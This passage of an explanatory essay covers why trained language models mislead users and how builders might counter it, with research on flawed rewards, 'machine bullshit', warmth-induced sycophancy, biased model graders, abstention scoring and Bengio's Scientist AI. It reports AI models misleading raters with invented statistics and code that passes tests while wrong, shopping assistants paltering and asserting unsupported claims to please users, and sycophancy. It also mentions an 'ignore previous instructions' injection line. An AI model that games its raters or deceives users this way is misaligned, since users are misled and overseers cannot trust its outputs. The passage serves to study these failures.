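The outputs barely became more correct. Each question had two options, so random guessing would give an error rate of 50%, and readers of the second model's arguments did worse than that.

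The trained models were better at defending wrong answers. Before training, an argument might start by supporting one option and end by supporting the other, which readers noticed. After training, the arguments were consistent, and some included invented statistics that readers found persuasive. The programs became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so the students relied more on their own tests. Some wrong programs passed every test a student wrote, although the model had never seen those tests. The students spent slightly longer on the programs written after training, so they weren't putting in less effort.

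The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which most people can't read in three minutes, so the experiment applies mainly to raters who can't check properly, though many real raters are in that position. The researchers also used the same method to train models on actual correctness. Those models became more accurate, and their wrong outputs misled people far less often. The problem therefore seems to have come from the flawed rewards rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

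Wen and colleagues also tried a type of probe that detects flawed code almost perfectly when researchers have deliberately trained a model to write it. On Wen's team's own models, the probe did little better than guessing, so developers can't rely on a probe to catch behavior that a model learned from a bad reward.

### When claims stop following beliefs

A model that gives more false answers after training may have acquired false beliefs, or it may have stopped reporting the beliefs it has. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, separate the two with an index of indifference to truth, which is what Harry Frankfurt meant by "bullshit". For each statement, they record the model's belief p, the probability it gives to "true" in a multiple-choice question, and its claim y, which is 1 if it asserts the statement and 0 if it denies it. The index is

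BI = 1 − |r|, with r = (μ₁ − μ₀)/σ × √(q(1 − q)).

Here μ₁ and μ₀ are the average beliefs behind the model's assertions and denials, σ is the standard deviation of all the beliefs, and q is the share of assertions. The quantity r is simply the correlation between beliefs and claims. This example applies the formula to four invented sets of claims about whether a product has a certain feature:

| Model's belief that the feature is present | Sincere | Too positive | Indifferent | Lying |
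|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| 0.7 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| 0.3 | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| 0.1 | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Correlation r | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0 | −0.95 |
| Index | 0.05 | 0.27 | 1 | 0.05 |

A consistent liar gets the same low index as a sincere speaker, because both have to keep track of the truth, so the sign of r is needed to distinguish them. A model that sincerely believes the myth about Colbert also gets a low index. The index is undefined for a model that says "yes" to everything, even though such a model is as indifferent to the truth as possible.

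Liang and colleagues applied the index to shopping assistants trained to maximize users' immediate satisfaction. The user wanted a product with a certain feature but could see only the prices. The assistant's information showed that the cheapest product had the feature, showed that it didn't, or didn't settle the question.

Before this training, Llama-3-8B claimed that the product had the feature in 11.8% of cases where its information showed otherwise, and in 20.9% of cases where it had no information. After training, it made the claim in 67.9% and 84.5% of those cases. The index rose by 0.285. The model's claims lost much more accuracy than its beliefs did, so it had mainly stopped reporting what it believed. Users were happier and gave more than 80% of answers the top rating.

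This case is extreme because the training rewarded satisfaction before users could discover what they had bought, and because the models were small. On a broader set of 2,400 scenarios, the four kinds of misleading language the researchers tracked became only about 8 to 10 percentage points more common.

One of the four, paltering, is misleading people with true statements, for example by mentioning a fund's strong past returns and leaving out its high risk. It is especially difficult for a builder to deal with because a grader that checks each sentence separately would mark all of it correct. After training, paltering did more damage to users' purchases than it had before, and more than unsupported claims did.

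### A warmer style can cost accuracy

Developers often train a model's manner separately from its knowledge, assuming that one doesn't affect the other. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested that assumption on five models, including GPT-4o. They took 3,667 chatbot responses from real conversations and instructed GPT-4o to rewrite them in a warmer style without changing the meaning or the facts. They then trained each model to imitate the rewritten responses, without using a rater or reward model.

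The warm models had higher error rates on all four sets of questions, by 8.6 percentage points on medicine, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase was 7.4 points, although the paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30. When the user stated a false belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London", the gap between warm and original models grew to 11 points. It was 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness.

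Three checks support the conclusion that warmth was responsible. Training on the same conversations in a cold, concise style left accuracy about the same or improved it in the three models tested. The warm models' shorter answers explained little of the difference. Four of the five warm models also did about as well as before on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so they had not simply lost ability. (A developer who ran only those tests would have missed the problem.)

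The rewriting may be a weakness, because the researchers compared only a sample of 50 rewritten messages with the originals, and a warmer correction may well be a softer one. But a developer who trains for warmth would probably create the same sort of data. The result is also a reason to worry about Yazan and colleagues' finding that a warm style makes people agree more often with a chatbot's wrong answers, since warmth may make errors both more common and harder to notice.

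### Models as graders

Developers often replace human raters with a language model, which is cheaper but has its own biases. In *Reasoning Isn't Enough*, Barkett, Long and Thakur (2025) gave eight models 200 hotel reviews, half of them honest and half deceptive, and asked whether each writer was lying. They asked the question in three versions, which produced 4,800 judgments in all.

When asked a neutral question, GPT-4.1 called 94.5% of the reviews truthful and was right 54.5% of the time. It must have accepted 99 of the 100 honest reviews and 90 of the 100 deceptive ones. OpenAI's o3, which reasons before it answers, accepted 75 of the honest reviews and 41 of the deceptive ones. But reasoning didn't always help. DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 called 92.5% of the reviews truthful, while the same company's V3, which doesn't reason first, called 60% truthful.

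The measures used for human judgments of truth, d′ for discrimination and c for bias, are also useful here. GPT-4.1 and o3 were about equally good at telling honest reviews from deceptive ones, with d′ of about 1.0 and 0.9, but their biases were very different, at −1.8 and −0.2. These figures suggest that GPT-4.1's main problem was its readiness to say "truthful", although judging a single review differently would noticeably change its d′.

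A bias like this weakens the reward for accuracy during training. If a grader approves 99% of correct answers and 90% of wrong ones, answer A, with a credence of 0.9, has an expected approval only 0.036 higher than answer B, with a credence of 0.5. Even a slight preference for confident writing could outweigh that advantage. With o3's rates, the advantage would be 0.136.

A hotel review is a poor stand-in for a factual answer, since the models had no way to check whether the writer had stayed at the hotel. Barkett and colleagues also interpret the lopsided results as sycophancy, which is doubtful because the models had not been told which verdict anyone wanted. A builder should test a grader on the kind of answers it will grade, using answers already known to be right or wrong and including well-written wrong answers.

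### Why text prediction leaves errors behind

Post-training has errors to correct in the first place because a good text predictor will make some even if its training data contain none. Kalai and colleagues prove this by comparing the generation of answers with an easier task, judging whether a given answer is valid. Half the items in that task are valid answers from the training text, and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can do the task if one counts an answer as valid whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of possible errors. The model's own error rate then satisfies

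error rate ≥ 2 × (share of items misjudged) − V/E − δ,

where V is the number of valid answers. The last term, δ, is the difference between the model and the training text in how often they produce answers above the cutoff.

If a person's birthday never appears in the data, the model can do no better than give the one right date and the 364 wrong ones a probability of 1/365 each. That is just below the cutoff of 1/364, so the model rejects every date, including the right one, and misjudges half the items. No date is above the cutoff, so δ is zero. The formula gives an error rate of at least 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or about 99.7%, which is also how often a random date would be wrong.

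The model could avoid these errors by always answering "I don't know". But people seldom write that where a birthday belongs, so δ would be close to 1 and the model would predict text badly. Post-training therefore has to move the model away from predicting text. This doesn't have to make its credences less accurate, because δ depends on how often the model produces certain words, and a model that doesn't name a birthday can still have a well-calibrated credence in each date.

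These results don't cover the Colbert myth. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, counted as a fact anything that the source of the training text might contain, whether or not it was true. A model trained on Wikipedia would therefore hallucinate only if it produced a statement that isn't in Wikipedia. The later version distinguishes valid statements from errors, but assumes that the training text contains only valid ones. Kalai and colleagues treat copied mistakes as a separate problem, "garbage in, garbage out", and note that post-training reduces some of them, including common misconceptions.

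### Paying a model to admit ignorance

Errors also survive post-training because developers choose models and methods by their scores on tests that treat "I don't know" as a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for that answer and the tenth gave partial credit.

*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) compares OpenAI's o4-mini with GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Although o4-mini had slightly higher accuracy, it answered almost everything and got more than three quarters of the questions wrong. GPT-5-mini often declined to answer and made far fewer errors.

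Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the instructions and score answers to match it. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs L = t/(1 − t) points. A model with credence c in its best answer can expect

c − (1 − c)L

points from giving it, which is more than zero exactly when c is greater than t. At a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 preprint prints 2, but its own formula gives 3.) A model with a credence of 0.6 can then expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points and should abstain.

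| Threshold | Cost of an error | Expected score at credence 0.6 | At credence 0.8 | At credence 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (ordinary accuracy) | 0 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 75% | 3 | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 9 | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

Kalai and colleagues tested the effect of this scoring on GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They used a simple method to reduce errors, in which the model answers a question twice and abstains if its answers disagree. The method lowered all four models' accuracy, with GPT-5's falling from 0.49 to 0.42. When the instructions stated that an error would lose 1 point, the method raised all four models' scores, with GPT-5's rising from 0.18 to 0.30. A developer would therefore reject this method when selecting by accuracy but adopt it when using the new scoring.

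Without the double-checking, all four models scored below zero when the penalty for an error was 3 or 9 points, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question. Stating the penalty made them abstain more often, but not often enough. Nobody trained the models on the scoring rule in this experiment, so it doesn't show how much such training would help.

A model could exploit the rule by giving vague answers that the grader accepts as correct. "Sometime in the autumn" is honest if the model can't be more precise, but it shouldn't earn the same point as the exact date. A heavy penalty for wrong answers can also make a useless model look good, since a model that never answers gets zero and beats any model with a negative score. The rule also depends on the model's credences, so a model that gives the Colbert myth a credence of 0.95 should answer with the myth at every threshold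 in the table.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

A developer can also have the model state a probability p with each answer and reward it for accuracy. Let y be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Using the Brier score alone, with a reward of −(p − y)², would be a mistake because the model chooses its own answer. It could say that the capital of Venezuela is Paris, state 0% confidence, and get the best possible reward.

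Adding a point for a correct answer prevents this. If the model's real credence is q, its expected reward becomes

q − [(p − q)² + q(1 − q)] = q² − (p − q)².

The reward is highest when the model states its real credence and picks the answer most likely to be right. Answer A would get 0.81, answer B 0.25 and a deliberately wrong answer 0.

This assumes that y records whether the answer is correct. If y records a rater's approval, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating the probability of approval. It would state 60% for A and 90% for B, with expected rewards of 0.36 and 0.81, so it would learn to give B. Its confidence would be perfectly calibrated to approval rather than correctness.

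### Rewards that don't depend on a rater

Some answers can be tested in ways that good writing can't influence. For example, a program runs or crashes, and a computer can check each step of a formal proof. The models that Wen and colleagues trained on actual correctness are direct evidence that rewards based on such tests help. But their two easy tests were also automatic, and training against them produced programs that passed simple tests and failed harder ones. Tests need to cover what the builder cares about, and the builder should keep some out of training to check whether the model has learned only to pass the others.

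Rewarding a model for passing tests also doesn't make it honest about its work. A model can write a program that passes every test and still exaggerate what the program does, so someone has to compare the model's description with the program.

Many claims cannot be tested automatically. A dictionary can show who coined a word, but someone has to find the entry, and an answer key can be wrong. Open-ended advice may have no answer key, so developers will probably keep using ratings for it.

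### Grading style and correctness separately

If a builder has to use ratings, they can at least collect separate scores for correctness and style. Asking the same person for both doesn't work well, because people confuse them. The three academics, for example, gave answers lower correctness scores for lacking depth. It works better to extract the factual claims from an answer, rewrite them in plain sentences, and have a checker with access to sources grade those. Someone else can then rate how clear and friendly the original answer is.

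The builder also has to choose how to combine the two scores. If they are simply added, an answer with an error can still win if its style is good enough, as B beat A in the first example. It is safer to let style decide only between answers that are about equally likely to be correct. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy jointly, or training on examples of people who disagree kindly, such as skilled therapists, but they leave open whether either approach would preserve both qualities.

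Grading each extracted claim separately can miss paltering, because every claim may be true while the answer as a whole misleads. To catch it, a grader needs the information the model had and has to judge what a reader would believe after reading the answer. A reader told only about the fund's strong returns would probably think it safe. The builder can test this by asking readers what they concluded and comparing that with the facts.

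A builder can also reduce sycophancy without retraining the model. The UK's AI Security Institute found that how users phrase their input, including how certain they claim to be, affects how sycophantic the response is. A system could therefore remove the user's opinion from a factual question before passing it to the model, so that "I'm sure Colbert invented 'truthiness', didn't he?" becomes "Who first used the word 'truthiness'?" This keeps the user's opinion from influencing the answer, but the model may still repeat the myth that Colbert invented the word from its training data.

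## Separating what was said from what is so in data and design

Removing a user's opinion from a question doesn't help if the model learned the same opinion from thousands of web pages. In ordinary training, a model learns to predict a page that credits Colbert with inventing "truthiness" in the same way as a table of instrument readings. Before training, a developer could mark which texts are someone's claims and which record established facts. The model would then have to work out what is true from both.

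The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and LawZero, the Montreal nonprofit he founded in 2025, are working on a design of this kind called Scientist AI. Its core is the Predictor, a program that takes a statement and returns the probability that it is true. So far Bengio and colleagues have published the requirements for the Predictor and a mathematical argument for it, but no results from a working version.

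### Two kinds of record

Bengio and colleagues call the marking step epistemic contextualization. It turns most texts into communication acts, so even a false text yields a correct record. One such record would be that the Flat Earth Society stated in 2025 that the earth constantly accelerates upward at 9.8 m/s². In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) called the same step a "truthification pipeline".

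The table shows how the step would treat different kinds of material. The examples about a lake are invented.

| Material | What the dataset contains | Form |
|---|---|---|
| A web page: "The lake is more than 100 meters deep." | "Page A stated on May 3 that the lake is more than 100 meters deep." | Communication act |
| "Red is the best color." | "Yoshua Bengio said 'Red is the best color.'" | Communication act |
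| A sonar reading | "The sonar at the center of the lake read 60 meters." | Factual |
| The output of a program, or a proven theorem | The output or the theorem itself | Factual |
| An open question about the lake | "The lake is more than 100 meters deep", with no truth value attached | Factual, as a hypothesis |

The last row makes the design useful. When a user puts a question in factual form, the Predictor has to estimate whether the lake is that deep, while an ordinary language model can only estimate what a person would write about it.

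Each communication act also carries its source, place of publication and date, so the Predictor can learn which sources are reliable. Anything that isn't a measurement, a proof or the result of a computation counts as a communication act by default.

### From records to a probability

The mathematics needs five pieces of notation:

- v_s is a variable for the statement s. It is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false.
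- D_n is the dataset of n records. Each record is a statement that somebody has observed to be true.
- P₀ is the prior, the set of probabilities before the system takes any records into account. It covers many possible causal models, which are programs that describe how some variables depend on others. It favors short programs but gives every one of them some probability.
- P_n is the posterior, the probabilities after taking the records into account: P_n(y | x) = P₀(y | x, D_n), where y is the statement in question and x is its context.
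- Q(y | x) is the Predictor's estimate of P_n(y | x).

Nobody can compute P_n exactly, because the number of possible statements and causal models is far too large. Training therefore adjusts a neural network to reduce a measure of error, J, which must satisfy

J(P_n) = 0 and J(Q) > 0 for every other Q.

The network can reach zero only by giving every statement the probability that the prior and the records justify.

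J must not depend on what happens after the system gives an answer. Developers may not train the Predictor on users' ratings, or choose between two versions of it by how well each performed after release. If the Predictor's forecasts turn out wrong, developers can add the outcomes as records to a later dataset and train a new Predictor on it. Training therefore doesn't reward a confident, well-written answer for the approval it would get from users, though biases in the records remain.

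Training could still produce a deceptive Predictor by accident, but Bengio and colleagues argue that this is very unlikely because serious deception takes many coordinated errors. If 1 in 100 of the possible Predictors made any given error, and a harmful plan needed 10,000 independent errors, the share that made all of them would be 10^−20,000. Their theorem doesn't assume independence. It bounds the probability of a dangerous Predictor by the largest share of dangerous ones among untrained Predictors with similar error, multiplied by how much training can increase that share. Neither number can be computed in practice, so the theorem shows what a builder would have to establish but doesn't certify any particular system.

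Some answers change the facts they describe. If savers read that a bank will probably fail, they may withdraw their money and cause the failure. The software around the Predictor therefore looks for a forecast q that would still be right after publication:

q = Q(y | x, do(Q̃(y | x) = q))

Here Q̃ is the answer the system releases, and "do" means the system sets this answer itself. Suppose the bank's chance of failing is 0.1 + 0.6q when the system publishes a forecast of q. Publishing 10% would make the true chance 16%, but solving q = 0.1 + 0.6q gives 25%, a forecast that remains correct after it is published. Other cases have several solutions or none, and the system then has to choose by explicit rules that people can audit.

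### Ten pages and one measurement

Suppose ten web pages state that a lake is more than 100 meters deep. The prior probability that this is true is 0.2, so the prior odds are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. A page is twice as likely to make this statement if the statement is true as if it is false.

If the ten authors worked independently, each page doubles the odds that the claim is true, but if nine of them copied the tenth, the ten pages together double the odds only once. Then a sonar device gives a reading of 60 meters. Such devices sometimes fail, but this reading is 20 times more likely if the claim is false than if it is true, so it divides the odds by 20.

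| Evidence | Odds | Credence | Share of texts that support the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten independent pages | 0.25 × 2¹⁰ = 256 | 0.996 | 10 of 10 |
| Ten copies of one source | 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 | 0.33 | 10 of 10 |
| Ten independent pages and the sonar reading | 256/20 = 12.8 | 0.93 | 10 of 11 |
| Ten copies and the sonar reading | 0.5/20 = 0.025 | 0.02 | 10 of 11 |

Counting texts gives copies the same weight as independent pages, and it gives the sonar reading only the weight of one more text. In the last row, 91% of the texts support a claim that should have a credence of 2%. Developers can delete exact duplicates before training an ordinary model, but reworded copies are harder to find.

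A real system usually wouldn't know whether the pages were copies. Suppose it starts with even odds that they are, and that a page makes the statement with probability 0.8 if the statement is true and 0.4 if it is false. Ten independent pages would all make it with probability 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107 if it is true and 0.4¹⁰ ≈ 0.0001 if it is false. For ten copies, the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.4. Averaging the two cases gives 0.454 and 0.200, so the odds that the statement is true rise from 0.25 to 0.25 × 0.454/0.200 ≈ 0.57, which is a credence of 0.36.

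That is much closer to the answer for copies, because perfect agreement among ten pages raises the probability that they share a source from 50% to about 96%. Dates and similar wording could raise or lower that probability.

### Whether factual form keeps its meaning

In many subjects nobody has measured or proved much. Bengio told the 80,000 Hours podcast that the records about psychology, history and society are usually all communication acts, and often contradict each other. It isn't obvious that a Predictor could learn to use factual form in subjects where it has seen hardly any examples of it.

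Bengio and colleagues would train the Predictor together with an Explainer, a program that proposes unobserved statements that might explain a record. When a record says that somebody claimed x, the Explainer must include "x is true" among its proposals, and the Predictor must give that a probability. If its credence in the claim about the lake is p, it should expect a page to make the claim with probability

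0.8p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.4p.

A page that makes the claim therefore raises p, and the sonar reading lowers it. Training adjusts p even though no record states the lake's depth.

But the system might come to treat "the lake is more than 100 meters deep" as meaning "most people believe the lake is more than 100 meters deep." A variable with that second meaning would probably predict the ten pages better than the real depth does. Bengio and colleagues reply that such a variable would fail elsewhere, because popular belief can't explain the sonar reading and the variable also has to fit paraphrases, translations and contradictions of the claim. They also expect facts to allow shorter explanations, since one fact about the lake can account for web pages, maps and measurements.

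They present these expectations as assumptions to test. The reply is convincing for lakes, but the worry is about subjects with few measurements, where popular belief may explain the records as well as the truth does. This is part of the latent-knowledge problem, which they say their design only partly solves. When a listener asked Bengio in 2025 which part of the program might be hard, he said he couldn't completely rule out such a drift in meaning.

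One proposed test is to ask about the same claim in both forms and compare the answers. For Colbert, the Predictor should give a high probability to "a randomly chosen article credits Colbert with inventing the word" and a low one to "Colbert invented the word". Another test is to ask questions in factual form on subjects where the training data contained mostly communication acts. A builder could do this with the lake by leaving all sonar readings out of training, then comparing the Predictor's credences with those readings.

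### Who decides what counts as a fact

With this default, a builder doesn't have to settle most disputes. For example, a record that somebody called torture wrong is accurate whether or not moral claims can be true. However, Bengio and colleagues offer no assurance that the Predictor would reach the moral truth, if there is one.

Some cases are still difficult to classify. One of their examples of factual form, "The Earth orbits the Sun", is a conclusion drawn from many measurements. In his 2025 talk, Bengio classed claims in scientific papers as communication acts. The later paper accepts observations from medical studies as factual data, but a builder would usually learn of those observations from a scientific paper. The builder therefore has to decide which reports of measurements to accept as measurements.

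Treating a measurement as a claim does much less harm than treating a claim as a fact. Suppose the builder treats the sonar reading as a claim by the boat's crew, which makes it only 10 times likelier if the lake is shallow than if it isn't. With ten copied pages, the credence rises from 0.02 to 0.05. If the builder instead enters one page's false statement as a fact, conditioning on it sets its probability to 1, and no later measurement can lower that.

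Marking doubtful cases as communication acts is therefore sensible. It also makes sense to record "the sonar read 60 meters" rather than "the lake is 60 meters deep", because the first record stays true even if the sonar was faulty. For the errors that remain, Bengio and colleagues suggest checking data quality and having the system abstain more often, though it won't abstain when a false record has made it certain.

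### Proofs as a source of labels

Formal proofs give a builder factual records that don't depend on anyone's reputation or writing. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reported that he had found it with the company's AI, Claude. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified it as correct the next day.

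Nobody can be persuaded by reading 17 million lines, so the length and style of the text did not influence the verdict. Before the proof, a contextualized dataset would have contained mathematicians' opinions about the hypothesis and the results of numerical checks, and the Predictor would have had to infer a credence from them. After the proof, the dataset could include the hypothesis itself as a fact.

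A proof checker confirms that a conclusion follows from certain axioms and definitions. People still have to check that the formal statement matches the claim mathematicians have in mind, but the statement is far shorter than the proof. To label a claim false, a builder needs a proof of its negation, since many true claims have no known proof.

Such labels would help separate truth from truthiness. A builder could collect true theorems with clumsy proofs and false statements with elegant but flawed proofs, then check whether a system's credences follow the proof checker's results or the quality of the writing. The geometry conjectures described earlier suggest that being swayed by a flawed proof is a real weakness, because the model often mistook a plausible partial argument for a full proof.

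Proofs can also test whether factual form transfers to unverified claims. The builder leaves the proofs of some theorems out of training but keeps what people wrote about those theorems, then compares the Predictor's credences with the proofs. A good result would be encouraging, but it wouldn't show that the method works for history or medicine, because mathematicians are unusually careful about what they assert.

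### What the design leaves open

Bengio and colleagues state what contextualization must achieve but don't supply a finished algorithm. A program would have to split the training collection into statements, identify who made each one and recognize irony. If a newspaper quotes a minister who misquotes a report, the program has to treat the newspaper, the minister and the report as separate sources.

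They also assume a reasonable prior and data that nobody selected to mislead. If the prior for the lake were 0.001 instead of 0.2, ten independent pages would raise the credence only to 0.51. If somebody planted ten false pages that looked independent, the system would assign a credence of 0.996 to a false claim.

Contextualization gives some protection against attacks. A planted page is evidence only that somebody wrote it, and a page containing "ignore previous instructions" becomes a record of those words, which the system has no reason to obey. But an attacker could still manipulate the whole collection or the program that contextualizes it, and Bengio and colleagues don't claim to prevent that.

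A Predictor misled in this way would still be honest in their sense, which requires it to report what its prior and records support. In 2025, Bengio said that, given enough data and computation, people could trust such a system whenever it confidently called a statement true or false. The 2026 paper defends a narrower claim about agreement with the posterior. For a chosen margin ρ, the Predictor fails if its answer is within ρ/2 of 0 or 1 while the posterior is more than ρ away from the same end. With ρ = 0.1, an answer above 0.95 is a failure if the posterior is below 0.90.

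Bengio and colleagues prove that these failures become rare with enough training. The proof assumes that Q converges to P_n on the questions users ask, so most of the work is in achieving that convergence. They list efficient approximation of the posterior as a task for future research.

### Whether existing models already separate belief from fact

The design would be less necessary if ordinary language models already distinguished claims from facts. A person can believe p when p is false, but can know p only if p is true, so a model that understands "believe" and "know" should treat "I believe p", "she knows p" and "p" differently.

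*Belief in the Machine* (Suzgun, Gur and colleagues, 2024) tested whether language models can separate what a user believes from what is true. In one task, the user writes "I believe that X" and asks "Do I believe that X?" The right answer is yes, whether or not X is true. In a larger version of the study, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), GPT-4o answered correctly 98.2% of the time when X was true and 64.4% when X was false. DeepSeek R1's accuracy fell from over 90% to 14.4%. The larger study also found that most models lacked a firm understanding that knowledge requires truth.

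Nature Asia (2025), in a press release on the study, gives averages for its 24 models:

| | Models before GPT-4o | GPT-4o and later |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy in confirming true statements | 84.8% | 91.1% |
| Accuracy in rejecting false statements | 71.5% | 91.5% |
| Drop for a false belief of the user's | 38.6% | 34.3% |
| Drop for a false belief of someone else's ("Mary believes that…") | 15.5% | 1.6% |

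The later models could usually judge whether a statement was true, and they could attribute a false belief to Mary. They had trouble mainly when the false belief was the user's own, often correcting the user instead of answering the question. All of these models are old, since GPT-4o dates from May 2024.

In *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts Depends on How You Phrase It*, Nguyen and Salim (2026) repeated this task with ten open models, including several recent Qwen 3.5 models, and 18 ways of expressing a belief. With "I believe", accuracy was 28 percentage points higher for true claims than for false ones. The gap was 50 points with "I vaguely remember", but with "I seriously doubt", accuracy was 14 points higher for false claims.

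Nguyen and Salim think the models are answering whether X is true instead of the question they were asked. When a model checked the facts in its written reasoning, it answered correctly for 25.1% of false claims, compared with 75.8% when it didn't. Telling the models not to check facts raised accuracy on false claims from 48.3% to 80.7%, averaged over "believe" and three similar phrases. Telling them to check facts lowered it to 37.2%. Much of the failure therefore seems to come from misreading the task, and a builder can reduce it with one sentence in the prompt.

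The right answer to every question in the test is yes, so a model that always answered yes would get a perfect score. The instruction may have worked partly by making the models more likely to answer yes. Adding questions such as "I believe that X. Do I doubt that X?" would help rule this out. Nguyen and Salim didn't test the closed models from the leading companies.

Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot in language models*, looked for the distinction between belief and reality in models' activations. They used texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." They copied small parts of the activations from one text to another and found one part that determined which color the model named. Copying this part worked almost equally well for questions about Anna's belief and questions about reality. Other parts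 determined whether the model answered from Anna's belief or from reality, without supplying a color.

This arrangement appeared in three models of about 7 billion parameters. A related task required working out what a character believed from what she had seen. Models with 3 billion parameters were unreliable at it, while GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 made no errors.

Existing models can therefore keep a belief separate from reality when the text labels each one. In these experiments, the text states that the cup is red, and the model only has to use that statement. Most web pages about Colbert contain no such label, and an author who writes "in reality" may be wrong. Neither experiment tests whether a model can infer what is true when no reliable source has stated it, which is what Scientist AI is meant to do.

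### Cost, timing and prototypes

Bengio told 80,000 Hours that the design is very close to current ones and won't take a decade to build. It would use the same raw data and much of the same technology. It could still generate text, because the Predictor can give a probability to the statement "the next word of this document is 'lake'". Bengio and colleagues haven't tested whether a Predictor would do this as well as an ordinary model.

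The design wouldn't start from an existing language model, so a developer would have to pay for a full training run as well as for contextualizing the data. The Explainer would also increase the computation needed for each answer. If it proposed 20 explanations of five statements each, the Predictor would have to evaluate about 100 statements to answer one question.

LawZero began with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check* (2026). In September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced up to 300 million Canadian dollars from Canada and Germany. It plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, starting with a guardrail that estimates whether another AI system's action would cause harm and blocks the action if the risk is too high. The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* also describes a tool attached to existing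 models as the immediate goal and a new model as a later possibility.

As of early December 2026, LawZero does not appear to have published results from any prototype. Its announcement of the paper, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), describes experiments it proposes to run. A successful guardrail would be evidence that the system can predict harm, but a builder would still need the tests of factual form described above.

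In the meantime, a builder can apply the same distinction outside the model. A language model only extracts the claims, while a database can store who made each claim and when, group pages that share a source, and update the odds as in the lake example. The builder then has to estimate each source's reliability, and the results are sensitive to those estimates. If each page about the lake were 1.2 times as likely to make a true statement as a false one, instead of twice as likely, ten independent pages would give a credence of 0.61 instead of 0.996.

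## Telling users how well supported a claim is

A system may give the claim about Colbert a credence of 1%, but its users see only its answers. If it phrases every answer with the same confidence, they can't tell its guesses from the answers it has good evidence for. The builder therefore needs a way to express the system's internal numbers in words.

### From numbers to wording

Cochinescu (2026), in *Truth for Believable AI*, describes an expression layer, which is software that sits between a language model and the user and decides how to phrase each claim. The model itself doesn't change. The layer works in four steps:

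1. **Estimate confidence in two ways.** One estimate is the average probability of the answer's tokens. The other is the share of eight sampled answers that agree with the model's main answer.
2. **Keep the lower estimate.** If the token probability is 0.94 and the agreement is 0.25, the confidence is 0.25. One inflated estimate can't produce a confident answer, though one noisy estimate can cause needless hedging.
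3. **Tag the claim with its origin.** A claim can come from the model's own parameters, a retrieved document, a derivation from another claim, or the user. The software records which route produced the claim, so no model has to guess.
4. **Look up the wording** in a fixed table.

| Origin of the claim | Confidence below 0.40 | 0.40 to 0.75 | 0.75 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own parameters | Decline | Low-confidence hedge | Assert |
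| Retrieved document | Low-confidence hedge | High-confidence hedge | Assert |
| Derived from another claim | Decline | Low-confidence hedge | High-confidence hedge |
| The user | Low-confidence hedge | High-confidence hedge | High-confidence hedge |

If the model recalls from its parameters that Caracas is the capital of Venezuela, with a confidence of 0.9, the layer asserts it. If the system derives Venezuela's continent from its capital, also at 0.9, the layer uses a high-confidence hedge, because it never asserts derived claims. If the user supplied a claim and the confidence is 0.3, the layer uses a low-confidence hedge, its least certain wording. It would decline to state a claim recalled from the model's parameters at 0.3.

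The layer would assert the Colbert myth if the model had learned it, because both confidence estimates would be high. It could also assert the claims in a retrieved copy of the press release, since the tag records that a claim came from a document but not whether the document is reliable.

The layer also stores claims between conversations. When a user corrects a stored claim, the layer accepts the correction if its confidence in the old claim is below 0.75 or if a retrieved document supports the new one. A user can therefore overwrite any claim below that threshold, even when a document contradicts the correction.

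### How the layer performed

Cochinescu tested the layer on Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, which has only 0.5 billion parameters, in 120 simulated conversations built on 60 facts about countries' capitals. The model knew 45 of the 60 capitals. The comparisons included a version that asserted everything and one that hedged everything. Of seven checks set before the test, the layer failed four:

| Check | Required | Result |
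|---|---|---|
| Wording matches accuracy, using token probability | Calibration error at least 0.02 below both comparison versions | Failed |
| Wording matches accuracy, using agreement between samples | Same | Failed |
| Memory reduces self-contradiction | By at least 3 points | Failed (2.9) |
| Origin tags reduce confidently stated falsehoods | By at least 2 points | Failed (1.2) |
| Every admission of error matches a logged change | 100% | Passed (42 of 42) |
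| The layer accepts false corrections less often than true ones | By at least 10 points | Passed (42.0% against 87.5%) |
| Answers stay about as accurate as when the system asserts everything | Within 5 points | Passed (1.8 points higher) |

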